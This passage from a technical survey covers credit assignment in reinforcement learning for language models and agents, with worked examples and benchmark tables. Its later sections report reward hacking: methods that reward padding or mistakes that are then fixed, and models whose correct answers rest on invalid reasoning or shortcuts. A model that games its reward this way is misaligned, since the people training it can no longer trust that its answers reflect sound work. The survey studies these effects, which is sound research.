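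In *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ask a general-purpose model one yes-or-no question about each step, instead of training a scorer, and add the standardized probability to the advantage. The same model worked for household tasks and web shopping, with a different question for each, and it identified useful steps in failed attempts. The wording of the question determines whether the score measures correctness, value or progress, so a developer still has to choose which to measure.

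The largest training runs have produced much less public evidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says OpenAI is believed to combine process reward models with outcome rewards, but bases this on OpenAI's earlier research and the o1 system card. OpenAI has not disclosed the training recipe for o1 or o3, so their success doesn't show whether step rewards are worthwhile at that scale.

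## Other ways to divide a reward among tokens

A process reward model has to learn what a good step looks like. Other methods start from the reward for the whole response and divide it among the tokens, which requires a definition of how much credit each token deserves. Researchers have used at least five:

- The advantage is the change a step makes in the expected reward if the current policy continues from there.
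- A counterfactual contrast is the difference between the outcome after the step and the outcome after a replacement for it, with everything else the same.
- A Shapley share, which comes from game theory, is the step's average effect on the score when steps are added one at a time, over all possible orders.
- An information score is the amount by which the step reduces uncertainty about the final answer.
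- Attribution inside a reward model measures how strongly the model's score depends on a token.

Zhang proves that an experiment can give an unbiased estimate of the counterfactual contrast. The researcher restores the exact state before a step, then runs the real step and a replacement from that state. Both branches must use the same continuation policy, verifier, length limit and rules for randomness. The estimate is the average difference in outcome between the branches.

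The result applies only to the contrast the researcher specified. If the current policy generates both the replacement and the text after it, the contrast equals the advantage, which VinePPO estimates. Deleting the step but keeping all the later text measures a different contrast.

To estimate a step's credit without restoring the state, a researcher must assume that nothing unrecorded influenced both the choice of step and the outcome, and that the data include both alternatives. If an agent's transcript leaves out part of the environment's state, it may be impossible to determine even whether a step's credit is positive or negative.

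### Redundant steps, corrected errors and lucky answers

The definitions disagree most clearly in three situations:

- A solution contains two steps, either of which is enough for success. Before the first one, the chance of success is only 4%, because the model rarely finds either.
- An error lowers the chance of success from 60% to 20%. The model then corrects it, which restores the chance to 60%, and the rest of the solution is right.
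- An error lowers the chance of success from 60% to 5%, but the model then guesses the right answer.

| Step | Advantage | Effect of deleting only this step | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sufficient step | +0.96 | 0 | +0.48 |
| Second sufficient step | 0 | 0 | +0.48 |
| Error, later corrected | −0.4 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Correction | +0.4 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Error before a lucky guess | −0.55 | 0 | 0 |
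| Lucky guess | +0.95 | +1 | +1 |

(The last two columns assume that a verifier can judge a solution with steps missing, and that the other steps stay in place.)

If either of two steps is enough for a correct solution, the advantage gives the first one all the credit. This is right for training, because the second made no difference by the time the model wrote it. Deleting one step at a time gives neither step any credit, although deleting both would probably make the solution fail. Shapley values don't depend on the order in which the model wrote the steps, so they give both steps equal credit.

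The advantage and the Shapley share both give the error a negative score and its correction an equal positive score, so the two sum to zero. Deletion gives the pair a total of +1, so a policy that maximized the sum of deletion scores could gain by making mistakes and then fixing them.

In the last case, only the advantage penalizes the error. It also gives the lucky guess nearly full credit, since writing that answer after that prefix earns the reward. This credit is correct when the reward depends only on the answer, so discouraging lucky guesses would require a different reward.

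Information scores can also reward a mistake and give no credit for correcting it. Suppose the model gives the right answer and a wrong one 50% probability each, then makes a mistake that raises the wrong answer to 95%. Its entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.20 nats, so the mistake counts as informative. If a later step corrects the mistake and raises the right answer to 95%, the entropy stays at 0.20 and the correction scores zero.

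### Return decomposition and hindsight

*RUDDER* (2018) introduced an influential way to redistribute a delayed reward. A recurrent network learns to predict an episode's total reward from the actions so far, and each action's reward is the change it causes in that prediction. For text, this change equals the TD error of a critic with γ = 1, so prediction errors distort the rewards just as a critic's errors would.

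In a simple artificial task where the reward came 10 steps late, RUDDER needed about 3,500 episodes to learn and a Monte Carlo method needed 10,900. With a delay of 50 steps, RUDDER needed 3,900 and the Monte Carlo method needed 73,200.

*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes two simpler successors. One spreads the reward evenly over all actions. The other learns a reward for each action so that the sum is as close as possible to the actual total. For a language model, the second method doesn't determine how the reward is divided among tokens. The last prefix contains the entire response, so the method could fit every total perfectly by assigning the whole reward to the last token and zero to the rest, which redistributes nothing.

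Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, start from the outcome and ask how much more likely it makes each earlier action. Let $h(a\mid s,R)$ be the probability that the policy chose action $a$ in state $s$, given that the episode went on to earn $R$. The weight on the action is

$$\left(1-\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{h(a\mid s,R)}\right)R$$

In the four-step algebra problem, the model uses the neat substitution in 20% of all solutions and 40% of successful ones, so the substitution gets a weight of $1-0.2/0.4=0.5$ in a successful solution. It gets no credit in a failed one because $R$ is zero. Since 80% of solutions with the substitution succeed, its average credit is 0.4, which is the true advantage. For the clumsy approach, the weight after a success is $1-0.8/0.6=-0.33$ and the success rate is 30%, so the average is $-0.1$, also the true advantage.

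The method removes noise from the credit given to irrelevant choices. If the model tidies the equation in one of two equally good ways, knowing that the answer was right doesn't change the probability that it chose either one. Then $h=\pi$, and the weight is zero in every sample. An exact critic at λ = 1 would still give this step +0.2 after a success and −0.8 after a failure.

The subtracted term, $\pi R/h$, depends on both the action and the outcome, which normally makes a baseline biased. Harutyunyan and colleagues prove that this one adds no bias when $h$ is exact, because its average is the same for every action. In the example, it averages $0.8\times0.5=0.4$ after the substitution and $0.3\times1.33\approx0.4$ after the clumsy approach.

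The difficulty is learning $h$. *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Alipov, Simmons-Edler and colleagues, 2021) called the algorithm largely theoretical because researchers had demonstrated it only on very simple problems with small tables of states. For language models, OPPO roughly approximates the same ratio by comparing token probabilities with and without the correct answer.

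### Dividing a reward model's score

A reward model trained on human preferences scores the whole response, but its attention weights may show which tokens mattered. These weights determine how much each token contributes when the model combines information from the text. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) averages the last layer's weights over its parallel attention heads and divides the score among the tokens in proportion to these averages. This method, called attention-based credit (ABC), needs almost no extra computation because the reward model has already calculated the weights.

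In a dialogue task, the average reward during training was 6.55 with ABC, 6.44 with an even split among tokens, and 5.78 with ordinary training, which puts the reward on the last token. The even split uses no information about which tokens mattered, yet it produced 86% of ABC's gain over ordinary training. Attention helped more when GPT-2 learned to write positive movie reviews, where the average was 8.32 with ABC, 6.60 with the even split, and 7.21 with ordinary training. In summarization, the three methods were nearly equal.

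Splitting the reward evenly among tokens could help when λ is below 1 and the critic is inaccurate, because it brings some of the reward closer to early tokens. Raising λ to 1 would also fix the problem of distant rewards, so a comparison with ordinary PPO at a lower λ can make redistribution look more useful than it is.

Attention weights are never negative, so every token's share has the same sign as the total score. Good and bad phrases in a well-rated response all receive positive rewards. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, address this with Shapley shares. They divide the response into $N$ units, such as phrases or sentences, and let $v(S)$ be the reward model's score when only the units in $S$ remain and blanks replace the rest. The share of unit $i$ is

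$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\left[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\right]$$

The shares add up to the full score. Units that always have the same effect get equal shares, and units that never have an effect get zero. In one movie review, SCAR gave negative rewards to the words "disturbing to sit through" and its largest positive reward to "moving."

An exact calculation for $N$ units would require scoring $2^N$ combinations, or about a million for 20 units. Cao and colleagues group related units and consider fewer combinations, so the number of scores grows only with the square of $N$. Token-level shares still take a lot of compute. On summaries of about 50 tokens, 1,000 training steps took 48 GPU-hours with token-level shares and 7 with phrase-level shares.

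The table gives the average reward on test prompts after training.

| Task | Reward on the last token | Even split | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive movie reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
| Dialogue | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

A language model acting as judge preferred SCAR's summaries to those from ordinary training 61.2% of the time, and its dialogue responses 56.3% of the time. The even split lowered the reward in SCAR's dialogue experiment but raised it in the ABC experiment, which used the same preference dataset and models of the same size. The benefit of spreading the reward therefore seems to depend on details of the training setup.

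All of these responses were short, with a limit of 256 tokens in the longest task. SCAR also requires a reward model that can score text with parts missing. A verifier that checks only the final answer would give zero whenever the answer was missing, regardless of the reasoning that remained.

### Why the same best policy can still be harder to reach

ABC and SCAR can both divide the reward without changing any response's total, so every policy keeps the same expected total reward and the best policy stays the same. Cao and colleagues use this argument in their proof for SCAR. For ABC, Chan and colleagues rely on the reward-shaping theorem of Ng and colleagues, but that theorem requires a function of the current prefix, and their function includes the score of the finished response.

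A way of dividing the reward can leave the best policy unchanged and still keep training from moving toward it. Suppose a response has two tokens, only the second affects the reward, and the method assigns the whole reward to the first. PPO credits a token only with rewards from that token onward, so the second token always has a return of zero. PPO then can't learn which second token is better, even though each response's total reward is correct.

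Ignoring earlier rewards is normally safe because a token can't affect them. But ABC and SCAR calculate the shares from the whole response, so a later token can change the reward assigned to an earlier one. An even split has the same problem. In a successful four-step solution, the steps have returns of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, so the last step's effect is counted at only a quarter of its real size.

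RUDDER avoids this problem if it calculates each prediction from the current prefix alone and corrects any remaining error at the end. The redistributed rewards then sum to the original reward minus a constant, and no later token can change an earlier reward.

### Token rewards implied by preference training

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model. *From r to Q* shows that the trained model nevertheless implies a reward for each token:

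$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}=r_t+V^*(s_{t+1})-V^*(s_t)$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the best policy when training penalizes divergence from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $V^*$ is that policy's value, including the penalty. The right-hand side is the original reward plus a change in a function of the prefix, so this reward shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. PRIME uses the same log-ratio but trains it to predict correctness instead of preferences.

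These rewards measure progress under the best policy, not the current one. If the reference model in the algebra example succeeds 40% of the time before the substitution and 80% after it, and β is 0.1, the implied reward for the substitution is about $0.1\times\log 2=0.07$, while its advantage under the reference model is 0.4. The reward is small because the best policy would almost certainly succeed from either prefix.

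The equality holds only if training finds the best policy. Preference data show which complete response people preferred, and many ways of dividing the reward among tokens may fit a limited set of pairs. The evidence that DPO finds a sensible division is encouraging but qualitative. In one test, a summary of a post about a job interview wrongly gave the salary offer as $250,000 instead of $38,000 and described an entry-level job as a management position. The rewards implied by a 2.8-billion-parameter model stood out at both errors, while the other tokens' rewards stayed about the same.

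### Adding token scores to the advantage

Some methods keep the group-based advantage and add a separate score for each token. In IAPO, He and colleagues measure how much a token reduces uncertainty about the answer $y$:

$$H(y\mid\text{prefix before the token})-H(y\mid\text{prefix after the token})$$

The method estimates each entropy by interrupting the reasoning with a short instruction to answer immediately, then reading the model's probabilities for the answer. It reuses stored computations for each prefix to avoid reprocessing the whole text at every token.

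IAPO also adds a term based on the token's probability. The term encourages high-probability tokens in correct responses and discourages them in wrong ones, which is meant to keep the model exploring after failures. On grade-school mathematics, IAPO shortened Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's reasoning by 47% without lowering accuracy.

The entropy reductions telescope over a response, so using them as ordinary rewards would be a form of shaping. But IAPO adds each reduction only to the weight of its own token, which changes the objective to favor informative tokens as well as correct answers. IAPO can therefore discourage a harmless redundant sentence, but a token can also gain weight by making the model more certain of a wrong answer.

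P2T, short for process-to-token, is the method of Wu and colleagues that adds step scores to GRPO's advantage. They define a token's influence as the change in a step's score if a meaningless padding token replaced it. Testing every token separately would be slow, so they use a linear approximation:

$$I_i\approx\nabla_{e_i}R\cdot(e_i-e_\varnothing)$$

The vectors $e_i$ and $e_\varnothing$ represent the token and the padding token in the reward model. One forward and one backward pass estimate the influence of every token in a step, without training another model. The approximation is most reliable for small changes, but replacing a token can be a large change. If either of two phrases is enough for a high score, replacing one at a time may also make both seem unimportant, as deleting one step at a time did when either step was sufficient.

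Each token receives the step score plus a bonus, which is half that score multiplied by the token's share of the step's total influence. In a step with 100 equally influential tokens, each token's bonus is 0.5% of the score. A token with half of a step's total influence gets a bonus of 25% of the score. Most tokens therefore receive much more from the step score than from the bonus.

On AIME 2024, P2T raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 40.3%, compared with 28.8% for GRPO. GRPO used no step scores, so some or all of P2T's lead may come from having step scores rather than from dividing them among tokens.

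P2T uses the absolute value of the influence, so a token that lowers the score of a good step can still get a bonus. A version that used the sign did worse. Wu and colleagues suspect this happened because the positive and negative terms within a step don't balance. P2T also changes the objective, because the scores it adds directly to the tokens' weights don't cancel over the response.

### A teacher that has seen the feedback

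A failed response often comes with more information than a reward of zero. A program may fail with an error message that names the line and the input that caused it. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, turn such feedback into a signal for each token. Their method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), gives the model the question and the feedback $f$, then has it score the original response again. With the feedback in its prompt, the model acts as a teacher for itself. The weight on a possible next token $a$ is

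$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid x,f,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(a\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

where $x$ is the question and $y_{<t}$ is the response so far. If a token's probability falls from 0.8 to 0.1 once the model has seen the feedback, its weight is −2.1. In one example, the model wrote a function that listed the numbers from 1 to $n$, and the feedback was "Don't include n." The largest changes came where the code set the end of the range, and most other tokens barely changed.

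SDPO doesn't generate a second response, so it adds little computation. It can also learn from error messages when every response in a group fails and GRPO's advantages are all zero. If the environment returns only a pass or fail, a successful response to the same question can serve as feedback for the failed ones.

Qwen3-8B scored 48.8% on 131 recent programming problems from LiveCodeBench when trained with SDPO, and 41.2% when trained with GRPO. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many responses. Training used these same problems and half of the tests from the final evaluation, so the results show faster learning on known problems but don't measure how well the model solves new ones.

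SDPO averaged 70.2% on science questions and tool use, compared with 66.6% for GRPO, when the reward was the only feedback. Almost all of SDPO's gain came from chemistry, and GRPO did better in biology with both models tested. SDPO's responses were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's.

Hübotter and colleagues also averaged SDPO's weights over each response, so that all its tokens got the same weight. This still beat GRPO, though a separate weight for each token did better. The improvement therefore comes partly from the information in the feedback and partly from weighting tokens differently.

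The weights depend on how well the model can use feedback. If it can't find its mistake from the error message, its probabilities hardly change and no token gets much blame. SDPO did worse than GRPO with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. Adding some of GRPO's advantage helped the smallest Qwen3 model but slightly hurt larger ones. The teacher also needs to change slowly, because training eventually diverged when the teacher was always the latest version of the model.

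SDPO trains the model to match its teacher, not to maximize expected reward, and Hübotter and colleagues acknowledge that its advantages are biased for the second goal. Venkatraman and colleagues warn that a teacher with extra information may favor reasoning that the model can't reproduce without it. For example, a teacher that has seen the solution may go straight to the right formula, and the model may then learn to skip the work it needs to find that formula. The privileged critic of Venkatraman and colleagues leaves the best policy unchanged when λ is 1, but it can't use feedback on the response it is evaluating.

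*Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* (2026) combines the two signals by using GRPO to update on correct responses based on their reward, and SDPO to correct wrong ones token by token whenever the teacher has useful information. The teacher's quality still limits how good these corrections can be.

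## Credit across the turns of an agent

In each turn, an agent's model writes a response such as a search query or a shell command, a tool runs it, and the output is added to the prompt for the next turn. Zhang treats this as a decision process in which each action is the model's complete response in one turn. The environment's output can be partly random, and the model may see only part of the environment's state. Zhang estimates that simulated shopping and household tasks take 5 to 20 turns, and that fixing real software takes from 20 to more than 100.

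The update changes only the probabilities of tokens that the model wrote, but the environment's replies still affect the credit those tokens get. Suppose an agent has a 40% chance of success and decides to search the web. Half the time the search finds a useful page and the chance rises to 70%. Otherwise the search wastes a turn and the chance falls to 30%. Searching has a true advantage of +0.1, but even with an exact critic its TD error is either +0.3 or −0.1, which average to +0.1, so the random replies add noise to the estimate without biasing it.

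Sampling continuations from the middle of a task is also harder. Re-feeding a text prefix restores the model's state, apart from rounding differences, but it can't unsend an email or restore a web page that has changed. Even when a program can restore the environment, running the continuations can take hours. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ProAct*, measured 3 to 6 seconds per turn for a 4-billion-parameter model. At that speed, sampling nine continuations from the start of each turn of a 30-turn task would add 4,185 turns, or 3.5 to 7 hours if they ran one after another.

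Yu and colleagues train agents on games such as 2048 and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. To save time, they estimate the value of a position by letting a random policy play out the rest of the game. This gives the position's value for a player who moves at random, which can differ greatly from its value for the agent.

### When a transcript can't show whether an action helped

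Hidden state causes a more serious problem for estimating an action's effect from past transcripts. Zhang proves that the text, the action and the reward may not be enough to determine even whether the effect is positive or negative.

For a concrete version of Zhang's example, suppose a server is stuck half the time and healthy otherwise. The agent restarts it when it is stuck and leaves it alone when it is healthy, but the transcript doesn't record the server's condition. Every run succeeds. Two opposite explanations fit these transcripts equally well:

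| Explanation | Healthy server | Stuck server | Success rate if the agent always restarts | Success rate if it never restarts | Effect of restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck servers need a restart | Both choices succeed | Only restarting succeeds | 100% | 50% | +0.5 |
| Restarting breaks healthy servers | Only leaving it alone succeeds | Both choices succeed | 50% | 100% | −0.5 |

More transcripts wouldn't help, because they would all show the same pattern.

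The example works only if the agent reacted to something missing from the transcript. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model chooses its actions based on its prompt. If the training data contain that whole prompt, any remaining variation in its choices comes from random sampling, and averages over many runs give the right gradient even when the environment's state is hidden. The problem is more likely to arise when a researcher trains a model on another system's logs, or when software removes part of what the agent read.

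### GAE with the turn as the action

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Turn-PPO*, apply GAE to whole turns. If $s_k$ is the full history before turn $k$, including the environment's latest reply, then

$$\delta_k=r_k+\gamma\hat V(s_{k+1})-\hat V(s_k),\qquad \hat A_k=\delta_k+\gamma\lambda\,\hat A_{k+1}$$

The critic makes one prediction per turn, just before the model responds, and every token in the response gets the advantage $\hat A_k$.

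Treating each turn, rather than each token, as an action greatly changes the effect of λ. Suppose the model takes 30 turns and writes 30,000 tokens. The final reward has a weight of $\lambda^{29}$ in the first turn's advantage, but only $\lambda^{29{,}999}$ in the first token's advantage if each token is an action.

| λ | Weight of the final reward, 30 turns | Weight of the final reward, 30,000 tokens |
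|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.23 | 5 × 10⁻⁶⁶⁹ |
| 0.99 | 0.75 | 10⁻¹³¹ |
| 0.999 | 0.97 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

A token-level λ of about 0.99995 would give the final reward the same weight as a turn-level λ of 0.95. Li and colleagues say that γ and λ must both be 1 at the token level, but that γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9 worked well at the turn level. Their token-level claim is too strong, since the length-adaptive λ used for GLM-5.2 is slightly below 1.

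Li and colleagues also argue that turns make the critic's task easier. The history grows by one token at a time within a response, but by a whole block of tool output between responses. They suggest that a token-level critic handles this mixture by predicting values that are too close to the average. In the experiments with SP3O, training the critic at only a few points also helped, which suggests another possible explanation.

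Turn-PPO also changes the clipping, by multiplying the probability ratios of all the tokens in a response and clipping the product. If each token in a 200-token response has become 0.1% more likely, the product is 1.22, which is past the usual limit of 1.2. Turn-PPO therefore clips far more often than token-level PPO, and its results reflect both changes. The table gives average rewards, on a different scale for each task. WebShop is a simulated online store.

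| Task | Model | GRPO | Token-level PPO | Turn-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B, thinking off | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B, thinking on | Crashed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban | Qwen2.5-3B | Crashed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban | Qwen2.5-7B | Crashed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

Turn-PPO's lead over token-level PPO is small on WebShop and substantial on Sokoban. Li and colleagues could not stop GRPO's crashes on WebShop by removing the division by the standard deviation, removing the penalty for drifting from the reference model, or using more varied prompts. They blame the crashes on GRPO giving every turn the same credit, but other teams have trained GRPO on Sokoban and reported scores, so the crashes may depend partly on the setup.

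Hou and colleagues got the opposite result with a 30-billion-parameter model that used Python to solve hard mathematics problems. After 400 updates, the model scored 89.8% on AIME 2025 with token-level credit, compared with 85.8% and 87.3% with two versions of turn-level credit. Turn length may explain the disagreement. In Turn-PPO's shopping task, the prompt limited each response to 300 words. A mathematics agent can write a long argument in one turn, so a single advantage for the turn gives more decisions the same credit.

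### Combining turn and token credit

One can also assign credit at both levels. ArCHer (Zhou et al., 2024) introduced this approach for language-model agents. Its critic learns the value of whole utterances, and those values guide a policy that learns token by token.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, train one critic with two outputs. One predicts the value before each response, and the other predicts the value before each token. GAE then runs separately over turns and over tokens. For token $j$ of turn $k$, the combined advantage is

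$$\hat A_{k,j}=\hat A_k^{\text{turn}}+\alpha\left(\hat A_{k,j}^{\text{tok}}-\bar A_k^{\text{tok}}\right)$$

Here $\bar A_k^{\text{tok}}$ is the average token advantage in the response, and $\alpha$ scales the differences between tokens. Suppose a response has a turn advantage of 0.2, and its four tokens have advantages of 0.6, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Their average is 0.4, so with $\alpha = 1$ the combined advantages are 0.4, 0.4, 0 and 0, which still average 0.2. Adding the token advantages without first subtracting their average would give an average of 0.6, which counts the success of the whole response twice.

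VETTA uses γ = λ = 1 for tokens and 0.95 for both at the turn level. At these settings, a token's advantage is the total reward still to come minus the critic's prediction. That reward is the same for every token in a response, so centering cancels it:

$$\hat A_{k,j}^{\text{tok}}-\bar A_k^{\text{tok}}=\bar V_k-\hat V(s_{k,j})$$

where $\bar V_k$ is the critic's average prediction over the response. The differences between tokens therefore come entirely from the critic. If its predictions are flat, they vanish and only the turn advantage remains. If its predictions are wrong, they can bias the gradient, because $\bar V_k$ includes predictions made after the token in question.

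The table gives success rates in percent. ScienceWorld is a text simulation of school science experiments.

| Task | GRPO | GiGPO | Token-level PPO | Turn-PPO | VETTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, reward mainly for success | 28.7 | 63.8 | 35.4 | 78.1 | 84.9 |
| Sokoban, frequent rewards | 60.9 | 47.7 | 29.2 | 78.7 | 80.7 |
| ScienceWorld | 38.1 | 40.2 | 40.6 | 50.7 | 52.2 |

Turn-PPO achieves most of VETTA's improvement over token-level PPO, which suggests that much of the improvement comes from turn-level credit. With a 7-billion-parameter model, VETTA scored 95.5% on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and Turn-PPO scored 94.3%. On WebShop, VETTA scored 76.0%, just above the 75.2% reported for GiGPO, a method without a critic.

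Chen and colleagues tested the centering on WebShop with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The success rate was 72.8% with centering and 55.0% without it. But this experiment used α = 3, so removing the centering also tripled the token advantages' effect on the response as a whole. Turn-level credit from a critic trained only on turns is a fairer comparison, and it reached 68.0%.

VETTA's critic keeps only the first two of the pretrained model's 28 layers. This cut the time spent on the critic by about 87% on ALFWorld and 91% on WebShop, and success rates were higher than with all 28 layers. Judging progress in these simulations may not require a large critic, but this is little evidence about whether judging a half-finished software project would.

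### Comparing actions taken from the same state

*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces GiGPO, a method that assigns turn-level credit without a critic. Several attempts at one task often reach the same state, such as the same page of search results, and GiGPO compares what the agent did next each time. Finding the repeated states requires no extra sampling and adds less than 0.002% to the running time.

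Suppose a group of attempts reaches the same results page 20 times. The agent opens product A ten times and succeeds in eight of those attempts. It opens product B ten times and succeeds in two. The average return from the page is 0.5, so opening A gets +0.5 after a success and −0.5 after a failure, for an average of +0.3. GiGPO multiplies this comparison by a weight and adds it to GRPO's advantage for the whole attempt, as *State2State* (2026) explains. (It can also divide each comparison by the standard deviation, which this example leaves out.)

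The agent can visit the page twice in one attempt, for example if it opens the wrong product, goes back, opens the right one and buys it. Both clicks lead to the same success, so without discounting they get the same return. With γ = 0.95, the return is $0.95^3 \approx 0.86$ for the wrong click and 0.95 for the right one. GiGPO therefore ranks them correctly, but only because the detour delayed the reward.

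*GAGPO* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the repeated states to replace the critic in GAE. It sets the value of a state to the average discounted return over all visits to that state in the group. It then runs GAE over turns as in Turn-PPO, with this average in place of the critic's prediction.

If all ten visits to product A lead to the same page, that page has a value of 0.8. With γ = 1 and λ = 0, every click on A gets an advantage of $0.8-0.5=+0.3$, whether or not that attempt succeeded. GiGPO's comparison gives these clicks the same advantage on average, but GAGPO removes the chance variation from later steps.

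This table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three random seeds. Zhu and colleagues ran all three methods themselves, using γ = 0.95 and λ = 0.8 for GAGPO.

| Task | Model | GRPO | GiGPO | GAGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 70.3 | 88.1 | 93.5 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen2.5-7B | 73.2 | 88.8 | 95.6 |
| WebShop | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 66.4 | 62.5 | 78.1 |
| WebShop | Qwen2.5-7B | 66.8 | 73.3 | 77.5 |

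These reruns reproduced GiGPO's gain on ALFWorld, but not its gain on WebShop with the smaller model, where Feng and colleagues had reported 67.4% for GiGPO and 56.8% for GRPO. GiGPO also did worse than GRPO in the version of Sokoban with frequent rewards.

On ALFWorld with the smaller model, GAGPO's success rate fell from 93.5% to 85.8% at λ = 0, and to 91.7% at λ = 1. At λ = 1, the advantage is the return minus the state's average return. A separate test of that kind of advantage scored 87.1%, so small differences in setup, or chance, may affect the success rate as much as λ does.

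Raising γ to 1 had a larger effect, lowering success to 82.7%. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to noise from distant events. Discounting also favors shorter routes, which helps when the agent has a limited number of turns.

Both methods depend on finding the same state more than once. Exact text matching worked well in ALFWorld. Halfway through training, each step belonged to a set of about 40 visits on average, and only about 5% of steps were in a state that the group of attempts visited once. For a state visited once, GAGPO's value is just the return from that one attempt. Exact repeats would be much rarer in a large code base or on the live web.

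Situations with matching text can also differ in value. The same page is worth less with two turns left than with ten, but the methods would treat the two situations as the same if the text didn't show how many turns remained.

### Training on each run as it finishes

Waiting for a whole group to finish is a particular problem for agents because their running times vary widely. If one run in ten takes far longer than the rest, a group of eight has a 57% chance of containing at least one such run. *Dual-Loop Agent Specialization* (2026) notes that each run may also need its own isolated software environment, which makes large groups expensive. Outside a simulation, attempting the same task eight times may be impossible.

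Hou and colleagues developed single-rollout asynchronous optimization (SAO), the method behind GLM-5.2, to avoid the wait. SAO uses one run per prompt and a pretrained critic, so it can train on each run soon after that run finishes, while the model continues to generate others.

The model's parameters can change during a run, so different versions of the model may have written different parts of it. SAO stores each token's probability from when the model wrote it. In the mathematics experiments, it left a token out of the update if the token's probability had since fallen by more than 30% or grown more than sixfold.

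SAO runs GAE over the model's tokens and skips the environment's. The last token of one response connects directly to the first token of the next:

$$\delta=r+\gamma\hat V(\text{start of next response})-\hat V(\text{before the last token of this response})$$

Without this change, a 5,000-token tool output would add 5,000 factors of λ between two of the model's decisions. Skipping the output removes only part of the environment's randomness, though Hou and colleagues say it filters that randomness out. The critic reads the output before it predicts the value of the next response, so a lucky output still raises this TD error.

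They compared SAO with GRPO on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with 128 runs per update for both. They gave GRPO the same filter for outdated tokens as SAO because ordinary GRPO collapsed after about 160 updates. The first four tests cover mathematics with Python, and SWE-bench Verified consists of real software issues from GitHub.

| Test | Before reinforcement learning (%) | GRPO (%) | SAO (%) |
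|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 80.4 | 93.5 | 97.3 |
| BeyondAIME | 53.3 | 70.8 | 74.8 |
| HMMT November 2025 | 75.2 | 84.0 | 88.3 |
| IMOAnswerBench | 53.3 | 70.0 | 74.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 23.0 | 27.0 | 29.8 |

The gain on SWE-bench Verified is 14 of 500 issues. A critic also did better in Wei and colleagues' terminal-agent experiments at 128 runs per update, so SAO's lead might shrink with larger batches.

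The critic was essential to SAO. When the team replaced it with the average of the last eight rewards for each prompt, the AIME 2025 score fell to 79.8%. Keeping the critic but updating it once per batch instead of twice lowered the score to 95.0%, and training its attention layers instead of freezing them lowered it to 90.6%.

Hou and colleagues' pretrained critic isn't public. In the *Li²SAO* experiments without a pretrained critic, SAO trailed GRPO by 6.0 points on AIME problems with Python after 100 updates, but led by 1.4 points after 500. The team removed the early lag by starting with groups of eight runs and switching to single runs once the critic could distinguish successes from failures. This version scored 64.6% after 500 updates, compared with 61.8% for GRPO.

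### Evidence from larger models and real tasks

The evidence for turn-level credit comes mostly from small models in simulations. Turn-PPO, VETTA, GiGPO and GAGPO were all tested on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, in simulated shops, households, puzzles and science experiments. VETTA's published error margins reflect repeated tests of the same trained model, so they don't measure how much results would vary between training runs.

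SAO was tested on a larger model and real software, with up to 300 turns per issue. But it assigns credit to tokens, which worked better than assigning credit to turns in the 30-billion-parameter comparison. Hou and colleagues report no comparison with GRPO for the much larger GLM-5.2. Zhang estimates that agents operating a desktop computer can use up to a million tokens per task, about eight times the limit in the SAO experiments.

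## How credit assignment shapes what a model learns to do

Misplaced credit can slow a model's learning and also teach it unwanted behavior. A badly initialized critic trained Qwen to stop early, GRPO's division by length favors long wrong answers, and adding up step scores rewards padding. These problems come from errors in how a method divides the reward, but a model can also learn unwanted behavior when the credit is accurate, because the behavior earns reward.

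### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A verifier that checks only the final answer gives the same reward to a sound solution and to one that reaches the right answer by luck or a shortcut. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, collected mathematics solutions with correct final answers from three models and had Qwen3-32B look for invalid reasoning, which it found in 20% to 40% of them. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports 26% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with Claude as the judge.

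Stronger models also take shortcuts on difficult science questions. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) estimates the shortcut rate of the three strongest models it tested at about 37% in mathematics, 22% in physics and 38% in chemistry. An automated check alone had given 31%, 13% and 21% before PhD-level experts labeled 300 solutions, so automated judges may undercount shortcuts.

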